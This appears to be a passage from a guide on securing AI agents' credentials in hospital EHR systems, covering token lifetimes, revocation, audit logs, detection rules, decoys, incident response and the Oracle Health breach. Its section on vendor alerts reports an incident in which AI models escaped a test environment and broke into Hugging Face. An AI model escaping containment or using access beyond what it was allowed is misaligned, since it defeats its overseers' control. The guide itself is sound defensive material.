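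Replacing keys on a schedule won't stop a thief who acts quickly. If the vendor changes the key every 90 days, a thief who copies it on a random day has an average of 45 days to use it, far longer than it takes to read every record. Scheduled replacement helps against old copies, such as a key in a forgotten backup or one that a developer deleted from public code but never cancelled. It also gives the vendor practice. A vendor that has never replaced a key may find out during an emergency that the old key is built into one of its programs.

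The text-messaging API key needs replacing too. If the messaging company allows two active keys, the vendor can install the new one before cancelling the old. If it allows only one, the agent can't send texts during the switch, so the vendor should make the change when no messages are due.

### Cancelling a stolen signing key

Suppose the vendor discovers that someone has copied the overnight signing key. The vendor can remove the public key from the page, but the hospital's server may have just stored a copy. If the server caches keys for 24 hours, the thief could get a last access token almost 24 hours later and use it for another five minutes.

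The table shows the longest time a thief could continue after each action, and how many records they could read in that time at ten per second:

| Action | Five-minute access tokens | One-hour access tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the public key, with a 24-hour cache | 24 hours and 5 minutes: all 400,000 | 25 hours: all 400,000 |
| Remove the public key, with a 15-minute cache | 20 minutes: 12,000 | 75 minutes: 45,000 |
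| Disable the client at the authorization server | 5 minutes: 3,000 | 1 hour: 36,000 |

Disabling the client works fastest because the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it, regardless of which keys are cached. The hospital can do this without the vendor. Disabling the client also stops the real agent, but if the daytime and overnight versions have separate clients and keys, the schedulers can continue working.

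If the hospital turns the client back on after an hour and the server still has the old public key in its cache, the thief's copy of the private key will work again. The hospital should first wait for the cache to expire or have its EHR company clear it, or else register the agent under a new client ID.

The vendor has to choose a short cache time before an emergency. Changing it from 24 hours to 15 minutes during the emergency won't help, because the hospital's server has already stored its copy under the old limit. With a short cache, though, the server may be unable to verify the agent if the vendor's page is unavailable for more than 15 minutes, and the agent will then stop.

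Epic caches a vendor's public keys for up to 29 hours unless the vendor's page sets a shorter time. If tokens last one hour, a thief could therefore keep access for up to 30 hours after the vendor removes the public key. The vendor may be able to shorten this by replacing the old public key with a new one and immediately signing a request with the new key. Epic's server won't recognize the new key, so it will fetch the page again. If the new list replaces the old one in the cache, the stolen key should then stop working. The vendor should test this before relying on it, especially if the hospital has several servers with separate caches.

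### Why a revoked token may still work

In the table, access tokens survive after the hospital disables the client. Whether this happens depends on how the FHIR server checks them.

Some access tokens are random strings that mean nothing by themselves. The FHIR server has to look up each one, so it can find out immediately if someone has revoked it. Other tokens are self-contained. They include the scopes and expiry time, signed by the authorization server, and the FHIR server can check all of this without contacting the authorization server. If it checks only the token, it will keep accepting a revoked one until it expires.

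Hospitals that use Epic have been able to choose self-contained tokens since the May 2020 release, and the tokens in Oracle's examples are also self-contained. The format alone doesn't determine whether a token still works after it is revoked, because a server can accept self-contained tokens and still check their status.

Token introspection is a standard way to make that check. A program sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is still active. HL7 encourages EHR companies to offer this service. Oracle publishes web addresses for introspection and revocation, but a hospital can't assume from this that Oracle's FHIR server checks each token before answering a request.

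The best way to find out whether the FHIR server rejects revoked tokens is to revoke one on the test system and then use it. If the server still accepts it, the hospital should assume that revoked tokens work until they expire. It can shorten token lifetimes or ask its EHR company to turn on status checks. These checks add a little delay and make the FHIR server depend on the authorization server for every request. Caching each result for 30 seconds would remove most of the extra load, but a revoked token could keep working for at most 30 seconds.

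Revocation can also be slow because the systems involved haven't been notified of a change. When the hospital disables a scheduler's account, its login system records the change immediately, but the EHR and the vendor's app may not receive it until they next check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives systems a standard way to notify each other of such events. The login system sends a signed message that the scheduler's session has ended. The vendor's app can then close its own session, and the EHR can cancel the refresh token, perhaps within seconds.

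These signals are useful only if the receiving system acts on them. SMART doesn't require EHRs to support them, so the hospital should ask its EHR company and the vendor for a demonstration. The signals mainly concern people's accounts and sessions, so they would do little about a stolen overnight signing key.

### When an agent loses access during care

Short token lifetimes make access less reliable, because each renewal can fail. If the authorization server is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens will lose access during the outage. If the tokens last an hour and the agents renew them at different times, only about one in six will lose access.

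For the scheduling agent, this is a nuisance, because a cancelled slot may stay empty until the appointment desk opens. It would be much more serious for HL7's example of a lab monitoring service that alerts staff to dangerous results. If that service loses access and nobody notices, a doctor may take the lack of an alert to mean that the patient's results are normal.

Renewing a token early may be better than extending its lifetime. Oracle recommends getting a new token before the old one expires, although its server may refuse apps that try more than once a minute. If the overnight agent renews its five-minute token after three minutes, it can keep working through an interruption of nearly two minutes without giving a thief more time to use a stolen token.

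A token can also expire halfway through a task. If the agent cancels a patient's old appointment and then loses access before booking the new one, the patient has no appointment. The agent should check that the token has enough time left for both steps, then make the new booking before cancelling the old one.

Oracle can suspend an app's refresh token if the app's web certificate has expired, so a vendor that forgets to renew its certificate could stop the daytime agent at every hospital that uses Oracle. Oracle's server doesn't indicate to the app whether the token is suspended or revoked, so the agent can't determine whether to wait or stop trying, and a person has to investigate.

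Epic tells developers to warn users that an app may be unavailable and that they shouldn't rely on it in an emergency. An agent that sends alerts needs more than a warning in the manual. It should notify a named person as soon as it loses access, and staff should have another way to see the results. With these safeguards, five-minute tokens are reasonable for most agents. If the hospital still needs longer-lived tokens for an alerting agent, it should narrow their scopes to compensate.

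### When staff leave and projects end

Short-lived tokens don't help if an agent can keep getting new ones after the reason for its access has gone. The Ontario note-taker is the best-documented case of this in health care. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains how the breach happened.

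The physician had used his personal email address for the meeting invitation, against hospital policy, and the organizer didn't remove him when he left in June 2023, so the invitation stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed the note-taker, Otter.ai, on his own device and gave it access to that calendar. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the agent attended even though the physician hadn't been to these meetings since leaving.

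The tool used the physician's personal calendar, so disabling his hospital account wouldn't have prevented the breach, which involved no stolen credentials. The organizer could have prevented it by removing him from the invitation, or the host could have done so by approving each participant before the meeting began.

The hospital found out only because the tool emailed everyone on the invitation. Fifty-three recipients confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The rest had apparently left the hospital, so the physician may not have been the only former staff member on the list.

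The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital make the request itself. It also recommended that the hospital require hosts to approve participants in any virtual meeting about patients, and audit whether departing staff immediately lose all their access, including calendar invitations.

The hospital has since blocked AI note-takers on its own network, but the block would not have stopped this one if it joined from the physician's device on another network.

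For the scheduling agent, a departure could leave the following access behind:

| Who or what leaves | What may still work | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduler | Open sessions and a daytime refresh token | End the sessions and revoke the token as well as disabling the account |
| A clinician whose login an agent uses | The agent, with all the clinician's permissions | Give the agent its own identity, then disable the login |
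| An engineer at the vendor | Copies of any keys the engineer could read | Replace those keys |
| The vendor | Both clients, their EHR accounts and the text-messaging key | Disable the clients and accounts, cancel the key and confirm that the vendor has deleted patient data |
| A pilot project | All the access the vendor received for the pilot | Cancel it on a date agreed before the pilot starts |

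The second row probably applies to many hospitals. Brinsa reports that 35% of organizations in the Imprivata survey ran agents in clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, and another 46% used a mixture of delegated identities and service accounts. Delegation doesn't always mean sharing a login, but the agent's access still depends on a person who may leave. If the hospital disables that person's account without checking whether any agents depend on it, an agent other staff rely on may stop working. If it keeps the account open to avoid this, anyone with the former employee's password may be able to use it.

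Under Oracle's rules, an app automatically loses its offline access when the user loses access to the records it covers. The hospital still has to disable the user's account promptly, and someone has to tell the IT department that the user has left.

When a contract ends, the hospital needs to shut off the agent's access itself. Epic lets developers deactivate an app only before it goes into use on real records. After that, each hospital has to deactivate the app in its own system. If the hospital just stops paying for and using the agent, the vendor's signing key may still work. The contract should therefore name the person at the hospital who will disable the agent's clients and set a date for it.

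Pilot projects are easier to forget, because people often stop using them without anyone formally ending them. A department might try the scheduling agent for three months, lose interest and stop opening it. The daytime refresh tokens expire, but the overnight service may still be running on the vendor's servers and requesting a new token every five minutes, so an idle limit won't cut off its access.

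Sean Kelly of Imprivata, quoted by Bettelheim, suggests giving agents credentials that let them do a task only for a specified time. SMART doesn't put an end date on a client's registration, but the hospital may be able to set one on the EHR account behind it. A pilot agent would then lose its access on that date unless someone asked for an extension.

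## Detecting misuse and responding to a compromise

A hospital can revoke a stolen credential only after it learns of the theft. A single request from a thief looks normal because it uses a valid token and a known client ID for a task the scheduling agent is allowed to do. Theft can usually be detected only from patterns across many requests, such as where the requests come from and how many patients they cover.

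### Records that can reveal a thief

| What the log records | What would look wrong for the scheduling agent |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A token that the vendor has no record of requesting, or one in use from two places |
| Client | The overnight client making requests at noon |
| Network address | Requests from outside the vendor's usual addresses |
| User the agent acted for | Requests on behalf of a scheduler who is on vacation |
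| Task | Phone numbers fetched during a job that only counts open slots |
| Patients touched | Far more patients than have upcoming appointments |
| Reads and writes | A burst of cancellations from an agent that mostly reads |

The first three rows help most against a thief who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. They don't help if someone tricks the agent or works from inside the vendor's systems, because the requests then come from the usual place. In those cases, only the last three rows are likely to reveal the misuse.

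A good way to find copied tokens is to compare the vendor software's log of every request it sends with the EHR's log of every request it receives. If a thief uses a copied token from another computer, the request will appear only in the EHR's log. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, which defines the standard FHIR audit record, recommends that every system involved in an event log it, and describes missing or conflicting entries as a sign of a security problem.

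The agent can attach a unique number to each request so the entries can be matched. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* recommends recording this number when it is available. IHE is a group that writes detailed guides to using health data standards. The vendor should store its log where the agent can't edit it, since an intruder could otherwise add the missing entries. For the EHR, HL7 advises that servers generally shouldn't accept requests to change or delete audit records.

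### What FHIR audit records leave out

An audit record in FHIR has fields for most of the details in the table, but many are optional. In the draft of FHIR's next version, a valid record can omit the patient, the search terms and the network address. The hospital should therefore make a few requests with a test token and check what its own EHR records.

IHE's guide has two patterns for recording OAuth token details. The shorter one records the token's identifier, the client ID, the user and the purpose of use. Neither records the token's scopes or expiry time, so an investigator has to get those from the authorization server. IHE also defines an audit record for each access token issued. If the authorization server issued tokens that the vendor never requested, someone else probably has the vendor's signing key.

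IHE suggests logging no more than the last 32 characters of a token that the server can't read. If the whole token is that short, the log will contain a working credential. Logging a hash of the token would be safer.

None of these records has a dedicated place for the text the agent read or its reason for choosing an action. The standard purpose codes are broad, and "treatment" could cover almost anything a clinical agent does. The hospital will usually need the vendor's log to find out which task a request belonged to.

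IHE's audit pattern separates the user from the client program. The Swiss profile for electronic patient records, *CH EPR FHIR (R4)*, adds an entry for an assistant or "technical user" who acted on behalf of the main user, though it wasn't designed specifically for AI agents. HL7 Austria (2026) hosts an early draft of a European audit record for AI processing, intended to help investigators reconstruct what happened.

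FHIR also has provenance records, which show how data reached its current state. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires systems that follow it to label every record that AI produced or changed. The label doesn't show which AI was used, how much it changed or whether a person reviewed the result. A provenance record can include those details but is optional.

The guide is partly meant to help people find affected data after they discover a faulty model or prompt, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a meeting with one of the guide's developers. The guide doesn't explain how to record several AI systems working in a chain. Malte Sussdorff, whose software two German medical practices use, handles this by saving the speech-to-text output with its own provenance record before another model uses it.

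These labels are less useful after a theft, when the server's own audit log is better evidence. The labels cover data that AI wrote, not records it read. The program making a change also normally supplies the provenance, so a thief with the agent's credentials could leave it out or make it up.

### Detection rules for the scheduling agent

Suppose the hospital's EHR can't limit the overnight agent to the 6,000 patients it needs, so the hospital has to watch for unusual access instead. On a normal night the agent's searches return appointments for about 6,000 patients. It opens about 200 patient records to get phone numbers and moves about 60 appointments. It renews its five-minute access token every three minutes, so it uses about 160 tokens in eight hours. The hospital might start with these rules:

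| What to watch | Normal night | Alert when | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in search results | 6,000 | The total passes 7,500 | A new clinic starts using the agent |
| Patient records opened | 200 | The total passes 500 | A storm cancels hundreds of appointments |
| Appointments changed | 60 | The total passes 150 | The same storm |
| Access tokens issued | 160 | The total passes 200 | The agent restarts repeatedly |
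| Network address | Two vendor addresses | Any other address appears | The vendor moves to new servers |
| Hours of use | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Any request outside these hours | A delayed job |
| Requests missing from the vendor's log | None | Any request is missing | A logging failure |

If the number of patients whose appointments were read suddenly reaches 30,000, that is about 24,000 more than usual. Reading the extra patients' appointments at ten patients a second would take 40 minutes, but a running total would pass the limit after the first 1,500, or two and a half minutes. A morning report would arrive much too late. The reviewer should ask how long audit entries take to reach the monitoring system, because no rule can detect misuse before they arrive.

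The vendor also needs its own alerts. *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Means for Healthcare AI* (2026), by the health security consultancy Clearwater, discusses an incident outside medicine in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but by then the models had already taken several less noticeable steps elsewhere. Clearwater recommends monitoring every layer and limiting how fast agents can act. For the scheduling agent, an alert that an unfamiliar program had opened the vendor's key storage might come days before anyone uses the stolen key to access a patient's record.

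### False alarms

If each of the seven rules independently gave a false alarm on one night in 100, the hospital would get at least one false alarm from a single agent on about 7% of nights, or 25 nights a year. With 20 agents, it would get about 500 false alarms a year. Real thefts are probably far rarer, so almost every alert would be false and staff might start ignoring them.

Comparing related numbers can prevent some of these mistakes. The agent normally opens about three patient records for each appointment it moves. After a storm, it opens more records and moves more appointments, but the ratio should stay roughly the same. A thief reading 30,000 records would raise the ratio to about 500 records per appointment.

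The response to an alert can also depend on how likely an innocent explanation is. The hospital could disable the client automatically when requests come from an unknown address, provided the vendor has agreed to announce address changes in advance. If the alert is for a high patient count, the hospital could call someone before disabling the client. A person should usually decide whether to shut off an agent that reports dangerous lab results.

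A thief who takes records slowly could stay below the limits on totals. If the agent opens 200 records a night and the alert goes off above 500, the thief can read another 300 each night, or more than 100,000 in a year. Comparing the two logs should reveal the theft on the first night, unless the thief is working through the agent itself.

### Decoy patients and decoy keys

A decoy patient is an invented person whose record nobody has a reason to open. If the scheduling agent's client opens it, something has probably gone wrong. The decoy could have an old appointment, which the agent's search for future appointments wouldn't return but a thief's broader search might.

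If a thief reads patients in random order, the chance of opening at least one decoy is approximately:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − n/N)^d**

Here n is the number of patients whose records the thief reads, N is the total number of patients and d is the number of decoys. With 20 decoys among 400,000 patients, a thief who reads 3,000 records has a 14% chance of opening at least one decoy. At 30,000 records, the chance rises to 79%. The hospital would need about 400 decoys to have a 95% chance of catching the smaller theft.

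Four hundred invented patients in a real EHR could distort statistics, receive bills or take appointments from real people. A few dozen are easier to manage, but they work mainly against large thefts, because someone looking up one particular person, such as a man checking his former wife's appointment, would never open a decoy record.

A decoy key is a credential that looks real but that no program uses. The vendor could give one a separate client ID and store it beside the agent's real signing key. The hospital's authorization server would give that client no access and raise an alert whenever anyone tried to use the key. The malicious Nx packages collected every key they could find, so a thief who tested all the stolen keys would have triggered an alert if a decoy had been among them. Putting a different decoy in each repository, build server and backup would also show where the theft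 happened.

An alert from a decoy key means every real secret stored beside it may have been stolen too. Decoy keys cause few false alarms, though a security company's scanner might test one, as might an AI agent trying to fix a failed login. A thief who copies the real key directly from the agent's memory will never touch the decoy. The hospital should check that its authorization server can send alerts about a client with no permissions.

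### What to do first

When the hospital has good reason to suspect a theft, it should cut off access before it investigates. The table lists the steps in order and shows who can take them when the vendor holds the credential.

| Step | Who can do it | Reason for its place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the agent's client | The hospital | This stops new access tokens within minutes |
| 2. Revoke refresh tokens and end sessions | The hospital in its own systems, the vendor in its app | Existing access may continue after step 1 |
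| 3. Replace signing keys and every other secret the agent could reach | The vendor, or whoever holds each account | The intruder may have copied more than one |
| 4. Keep the logs | The hospital, the vendor and their suppliers | Routine deletion or a server rebuild could destroy them |
| 5. Work out which records the thief read | The hospital or EHR company, with the vendor's log | The hospital needs this list to notify patients |
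| 6. Find and review everything the thief wrote | Hospital staff | Patients may miss care because of a false entry |
| 7. Move staff to a manual process | The hospital | The agent may be offline for days |
| 8. Reconnect with narrower permissions | The hospital and the vendor | Reconnecting too early could let the thief back in |

The vendor should close off the intruder's access before replacing the signing key, and should create the new key on a clean machine. An intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems can copy the new key as well. Even after the replacement, the hospital's server may keep accepting the old key from its cache.

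The vendor should replace every secret the attacker could have reached, even if it has evidence of only one theft. In Maiti's audit, one file held 12 credentials, and the Drift attacker turned out to have taken email tokens as well.

In April 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned Oracle's customers that credentials built into scripts and automation tools are hard to find and could give intruders long-term access (The HIPAA Journal, *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner*, 2026). The warning followed an intrusion into Oracle's older cloud servers, separate from the health breach in the article's title. CISA advised companies to search their code, configuration files and templates for these credentials.

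Steps 4 to 7 can overlap. The hospital and vendor should stop routine deletion of logs within the first hour, and the vendor shouldn't wipe a server until someone has copied it. If only a few people are available, they should review the changes before counting the records read, because a patient with a falsely cancelled scan needs help sooner than one whose phone number leaked. The manual process must start immediately if clinicians rely on the agent for urgent work.

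The hospital can do most of this without the vendor, but only if someone on duty has the authority and access to disable a client. If the EHR company runs the authorization server, the hospital may have to call the company to disable the client, so staff should try this on the test system before they need to do it at night.

### A theft at two in the morning

Suppose the hospital connected the scheduling agent in a hurry. One overnight client can read and change appointments for all 400,000 patients, and the EHR accepts its requests from any address. The alerts work, but they can't disable the client automatically.

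- **2:00 a.m., Tuesday.** A thief uses a copied signing key to get an access token and starts reading ten patients a second. The real agent has already searched its usual 6,000 patients.
- **2:05.** The monitoring system receives the latest audit entries, which put the total above 7,500, and calls the analyst on duty.
- **2:20.** The analyst sees an unfamiliar network address and disables the overnight client. The thief has read 12,000 patients.
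- **2:25.** The thief's last access token expires. The total is now 15,000.
- **2:30.** The analyst calls the vendor. It keeps both signing keys in the same storage, so the analyst also disables the daytime client and revokes its refresh tokens.
- **3:00.** The vendor cancels the text-messaging and language-model keys. Both organizations copy their logs and stop routine deletion.
- **8:00.** The appointment desk opens and starts filling cancelled slots by phone.
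- **9:00.** The audit log shows five access tokens issued to the unfamiliar address. Someone used them to cancel 12 appointments, so staff restore the appointments and call the patients.
- **11:00.** A search for the same five token identifiers produces the list of 15,000 patients. Without the identifiers, staff would have had to separate the thief's reads from the agent's in some other way.
- **Wednesday.** The vendor finds that the thief copied the key from a backup nine days earlier. The hospital checks every night since then for tokens the vendor didn't request.
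- **The following Monday.** The vendor has closed off the backup and created new keys in secure hardware. The hospital reconnects the agent through separate reader and writer clients with new IDs, and limits the accounts to the 6,000 patients the agent needs.

The number of patients affected depends mostly on how quickly someone disables the client:

| Who or what disables the client | When access ends | Patients read |
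|---|---|---|
| The alert, automatically at 2:05 | 2:10 a.m. | 6,000 |
| The analyst at 2:20 | 2:25 a.m. | 15,000 |
| The appointment desk at 8:00 | 8:05 a.m. | 219,000 |
| The hospital, after a warning from the vendor two days later | Thursday | All 400,000, by early Tuesday afternoon |

### The Oracle Health breach

The 2025 breach at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, shows how much longer this can take. It began with stolen credentials, though it isn't known to have involved an AI agent.

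An intruder copied patient data from older Cerner servers that Oracle hadn't yet moved to its cloud. Oracle told customers that the available evidence suggested the intruder had used "stolen customer credentials", according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Warns Health Customers of Patient Data Breach* (2025). Hospitals' public notices confirm that someone got into the servers as early as January 22, 2025, but the notices from UMC Health System, Tri-City Medical Center and ChristianaCare don't explain how. Oracle's notice is therefore the main evidence about the method, and the quoted passage doesn't specify the kind of credential.

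Oracle became aware of the intrusion around February 20, about four weeks after it began. The HIPAA Journal's latest update puts Oracle's discovery on March 7, but a sample patient letter attached to *Breach Notification Update* (Nahra, 2026) gives that as the date a hospital learned of the breach. Kiteworks' *Your Hospital’s Patient Data Is Under AI-Powered Siege* states that nobody noticed for nine months, but that was roughly how long it took for one hospital group to hear about the breach.

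Hospitals then waited months to learn which patients were affected. ChristianaCare's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner Security Incident* reports that the hospital heard about the breach in April 2025 and received its list of patients on September 29. UMC Health System's *Notice of Oracle Health / Cerner Incident* (2026) reports that UMC didn't hear about it until October 20 and finished analyzing its list on January 26, 2026. Tri-City Medical Center's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner security incident* gives February 12, 2026 as the date the list was verified, 386 days after the first known access.

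Law enforcement accounts for part of the delay. AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident* says that investigators asked Oracle Health and all affected organizations to wait before notifying patients. Cerner told UMC that investigators had also directed it to delay telling hospitals. Yet AdventHealth heard about the breach in March and ChristianaCare in April, so any such order didn't keep all hospitals uninformed until autumn.

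The rest of the delay came at least partly from working out whose data the intruder had taken. Nahra, a lawyer for Cerner, describes months of reviewing data, identifying patients and finding their addresses. In June 2026, 17 months after the first access, Cerner described its New Hampshire mailings as "substantially complete", with letters sent to 60,247 people. The notices don't show how much of the delay came from this work and how much from law enforcement.

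Early counts gave little idea of the scale of the Oracle Health breach. In August 2025, The HIPAA Journal could confirm only 14,485 affected people from state filings. By October 2026, the total had reached nearly 20 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*). Oracle Health's attorneys told a lawyer for one victim that as many as 80 hospitals might be affected.

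One of them, Glens Falls Hospital, had stopped using the company's EHR on November 2, 2024, more than two months before the intrusion. Some of its patients' data was still on the company's systems, according to the hospital's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner Data Security Incident* (2025).

The hospital in the invented example had its list of affected patients by 11:00 the same morning because the thief read records through an interface that logged each patient and token. Copying whole files leaves no such list, so identifying the patients takes longer. A hospital could face that delay with an agent that can export records in bulk, or with a vendor that keeps its own copies of patient records. It should ask how the affected patients would be identified in either case.

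### What US law requires

Maiti summarizes two requirements of HIPAA's Security Rule that are directly relevant to agents' credentials. The access rule allows only authorized people or software programs to reach electronic patient data, so it covers AI agents without mentioning them. The audit rule requires ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold such data, so keeping a log that nobody reads doesn't fully meet it.

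The US government has proposed stricter security rules, which were still not final in late July 2026, according to Clearwater. They aren't binding until they are final, but a hospital can already ask vendors how they would comply.

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is its "business associate" and must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. According to the HIPAA Journal, the hospital then has up to 60 days from the vendor's notice to write to patients. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the federal health department and the local media within that time.

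Under these limits, almost four months could pass between the vendor's discovery and a patient's letter. The hospital can have the vendor send the letters but remains responsible for making sure they go out. Oracle Health initially told hospitals to notify patients themselves. Cerner later offered to notify patients and regulators for them.

A breach counts as discovered on the day the organization learned of it or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, according to Kiteworks. If staff ignored an alert in March and investigated in June, the 60-day notification period may have started in March. Law enforcement can ask the organization to delay notification, but only for a limited time.

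The contract with the agent's vendor can set much shorter deadlines. The hospital needs the vendor to call within hours of suspecting a credential theft, even if the vendor doesn't yet know whether anyone read patient data. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, recommends that the contract also require the vendor to preserve its audit logs, give the hospital access to them and allow an independent investigation. For the scheduling agent, those logs should include the token identifiers and the text the agent read, and the vendor should keep them long enough to investigate a theft discovered a year later.
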